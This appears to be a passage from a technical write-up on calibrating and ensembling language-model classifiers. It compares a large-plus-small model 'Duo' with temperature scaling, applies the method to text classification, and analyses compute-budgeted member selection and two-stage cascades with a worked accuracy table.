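Temperature scaling the large model alone gives at least 90% of the Duo's improvement. On CommonsenseQA, the second model lowers the NLL by a further 0.052, or 10% of the NLL that remains after temperature scaling. On the other datasets, it reduces the remaining NLL by between 2% (RACE) and 15% (OpenBookQA), with 22% more computation. It also lowers the ECE on five of the six datasets.

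The Duo's predicted answer differs from the large model's on 0.5% to 2.1% of questions. At least 89% of the small model's contribution comes from questions where it changes the confidence but not the answer. The small model mainly helps identify which answers to trust less, which a single temperature can't do.

Fitting a separate weight for each model matters. A single weight shared by both models gave a higher NLL than a temperature alone on three of the six datasets. Fixing both weights at 0.5 gave an NLL of 1.489 on CommonsenseQA, because nothing corrected the overconfidence.

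The result also holds for other pairs. A second model with 0.5 billion parameters gave 30% to 50% of the benefit of the 1.5B one. Llama 3.2 1B improved the probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, although it answered only 52% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, compared with 80% for the larger model. The largest gains over temperature scaling, 7% to 20%, came from pairing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2-1.5B. This may be because models from different families make less similar mistakes, but the Qwen model is also bigger and more accurate than the small Llama, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. In all 24 combinations of pair and dataset, the Duo had a lower NLL than the scaled large model.

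Fitting the two weights doesn't take many labels. Using a random fifth of the validation questions raised the NLL by at most 0.011 on five datasets. The NLL varied more on ARC-Challenge, where a fifth is only about 60 questions.

The comparison with two 7B models is much less convincing because those models were not temperature-scaled. With its own temperature, each 7B model has an NLL of about 0.525 on CommonsenseQA. By Jensen's inequality, averaging the predictions of two such models can't give a higher NLL than the mean of their NLLs. A scaled pair would therefore score at most about 0.525, compared with 1.925 for the unscaled pair. It might beat the Duo's 0.473, though it would use 1.6 times the computation. This could be tested with the stored predictions alone. Until someone does so, the paper supports adding a small second model, but not preferring it to a second large one.

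BLoB was also tested without temperature scaling, which it clearly needed on ARC-Challenge. Combining a large and a small BLoB model with fitted weights reduced the negative log-likelihood (NLL) there from 1.347 to 0.443. On CommonsenseQA, where BLoB was already well calibrated, the same step reduced NLL only from 0.361 to 0.355.

### From multiple choice to text classification

The Duo's formula applies unchanged to any classifier with a fixed list of classes, but the gains may differ in size from one classifier to another. Akturk and colleagues leave sentiment classification to future work.

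The rescaling will probably matter less than it did for the 7B model, which was almost certain of its wrong answers and so had an enormous NLL penalty to remove. In the stored text predictions of Pineda Arango and colleagues, temperature scaling lowered the NLL of five averaged models on tweets by less than 2%. A single overconfident tweet classifier would improve more than that, but hardly by a factor of five.

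The second model might or might not help. It can help with exam questions, which have one agreed answer, because a model that gets one wrong usually lacks some knowledge that another model might have. But many tweets have no agreed label, and if readers split evenly between "negative" and "neutral", a second model can at best confirm that the tweet is ambiguous.

Unlike moderation classes, the answer letters in a multiple-choice question are also arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect the models to favour "A". A moderation classifier may give "not allowed" too often overall. If both models do this, two positive weights can't correct it without an added offset, as in Platt scaling.

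The public collection would allow a direct test because it has stored predictions from both T5-Large and the much smaller GPT-2. Adding GPT-2 to T5-Large would raise the computation by roughly 16%, and fitting the two ensemble weights would take seconds.

### Choosing members within a compute budget

Greedy selection ignores differences in how much computation the models need. A team with a fixed compute budget can instead rank candidates by their improvement in validation NLL per unit of added computation. Suppose a model of 770 million parameters would lower the NLL by 0.03 and one of 110 million would lower it by 0.01. The small model needs a seventh of the computation, so it gives more than twice the improvement per operation, and the team adds it first.

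Giving more weight to a model already in the ensemble adds no forward passes, while a new LoRA adapter counts as a full forward pass even though it takes up almost no storage. This rule can fill the inference budget with small models when one large model would have been better, so the team should also compare the ensemble with the best single model that fits the budget, after fitting a temperature to each.

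### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap model on every text and a more expensive one only when the cheap model is unsure. If the cheap model costs $c_1$ per text, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a share *r* of texts goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + r\,c_2$$

With the 1.5B and 7B models, $c_1$ is 0.22 and $c_2$ is 1. A cascade that passes 30% of texts to the large model uses an average of 0.52 units of compute per text, less than half as much as a Duo, which runs both models on every text. The cascade uses less compute than the large model alone as long as it passes on fewer than 78% of texts. The texts it passes on take longer because both models process them in turn.

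Whether this works depends on how consistently the small model gives its mistakes lower confidence than its correct predictions. Suppose the small model is right on 80% of 1,000 posts and the large one on 90%, and the cascade sends the large model the 300 posts on which the small one is least confident. In the first column of the table, confidence is unrelated to mistakes. In the second, those 300 posts include 150 of the small model's 200 mistakes. They are also harder, so they include 70 of the large model's 100 mistakes.

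| | Uninformative confidence | Informative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on the 700 posts the small model decides | 140 | 50 |
| Mistakes on the 300 posts the large model decides | 30 | 70 |
| Accuracy of the cascade | 83% | 88% |

Both cascades cost the same, but the first gets only three points of accuracy for its money and the second gets eight.

Good calibration isn't enough for deciding when to call a larger model, since a small model that reports 80% confidence on every post gives the first column. Temperature scaling can't help either when there are two classes. Lin and colleagues suggest that their better-calibrated confidence could be used for this decision, but they measured calibration and NLL rather than routing, and the benefit depends on whether the ranking of posts by confidence also improved.

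Calibration does matter for the final probabilities. They come from two models, so each model needs its own correction, fitted on the kind of posts it decides. The small model has already produced logits for the posts that reach the second stage, so the team can combine both models with Duo weights without any extra model runs.

Zhou and colleagues found that Duos also improve the ranking. Duos separated correct from wrong predictions better than the large model alone in almost all cases, even though all the image classifiers had already been fitted with temperatures. Producing this ranking requires running the large model, so it can't be used to skip that step, but a platform could use it to decide which posts to send to a human reviewer.

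When a small model has low confidence in a label, a larger model won't necessarily do better. Both may have low confidence on the coffee tweet because readers disagree about it, and then the second pass is wasted. The benefit of a second pass depends on how much more often the large model is right. A team can estimate this by grouping validation posts according to the small model's confidence and comparing the two models' accuracy in each group. The posts with the lowest confidence may gain less from the large model than those in the middle.

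The opposite failure, in which the small model passes on too few posts, is harder to notice. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B that Xie and colleagues tested was about as confident on harder questions as on easy ones, despite making far more mistakes. A cascade with such a model in its first stage would pass almost nothing to the large model, and the low running cost would make it look successful. Also sending the large model a small random sample of the confident posts would reveal the problem, because the two models' labels would begin to differ.
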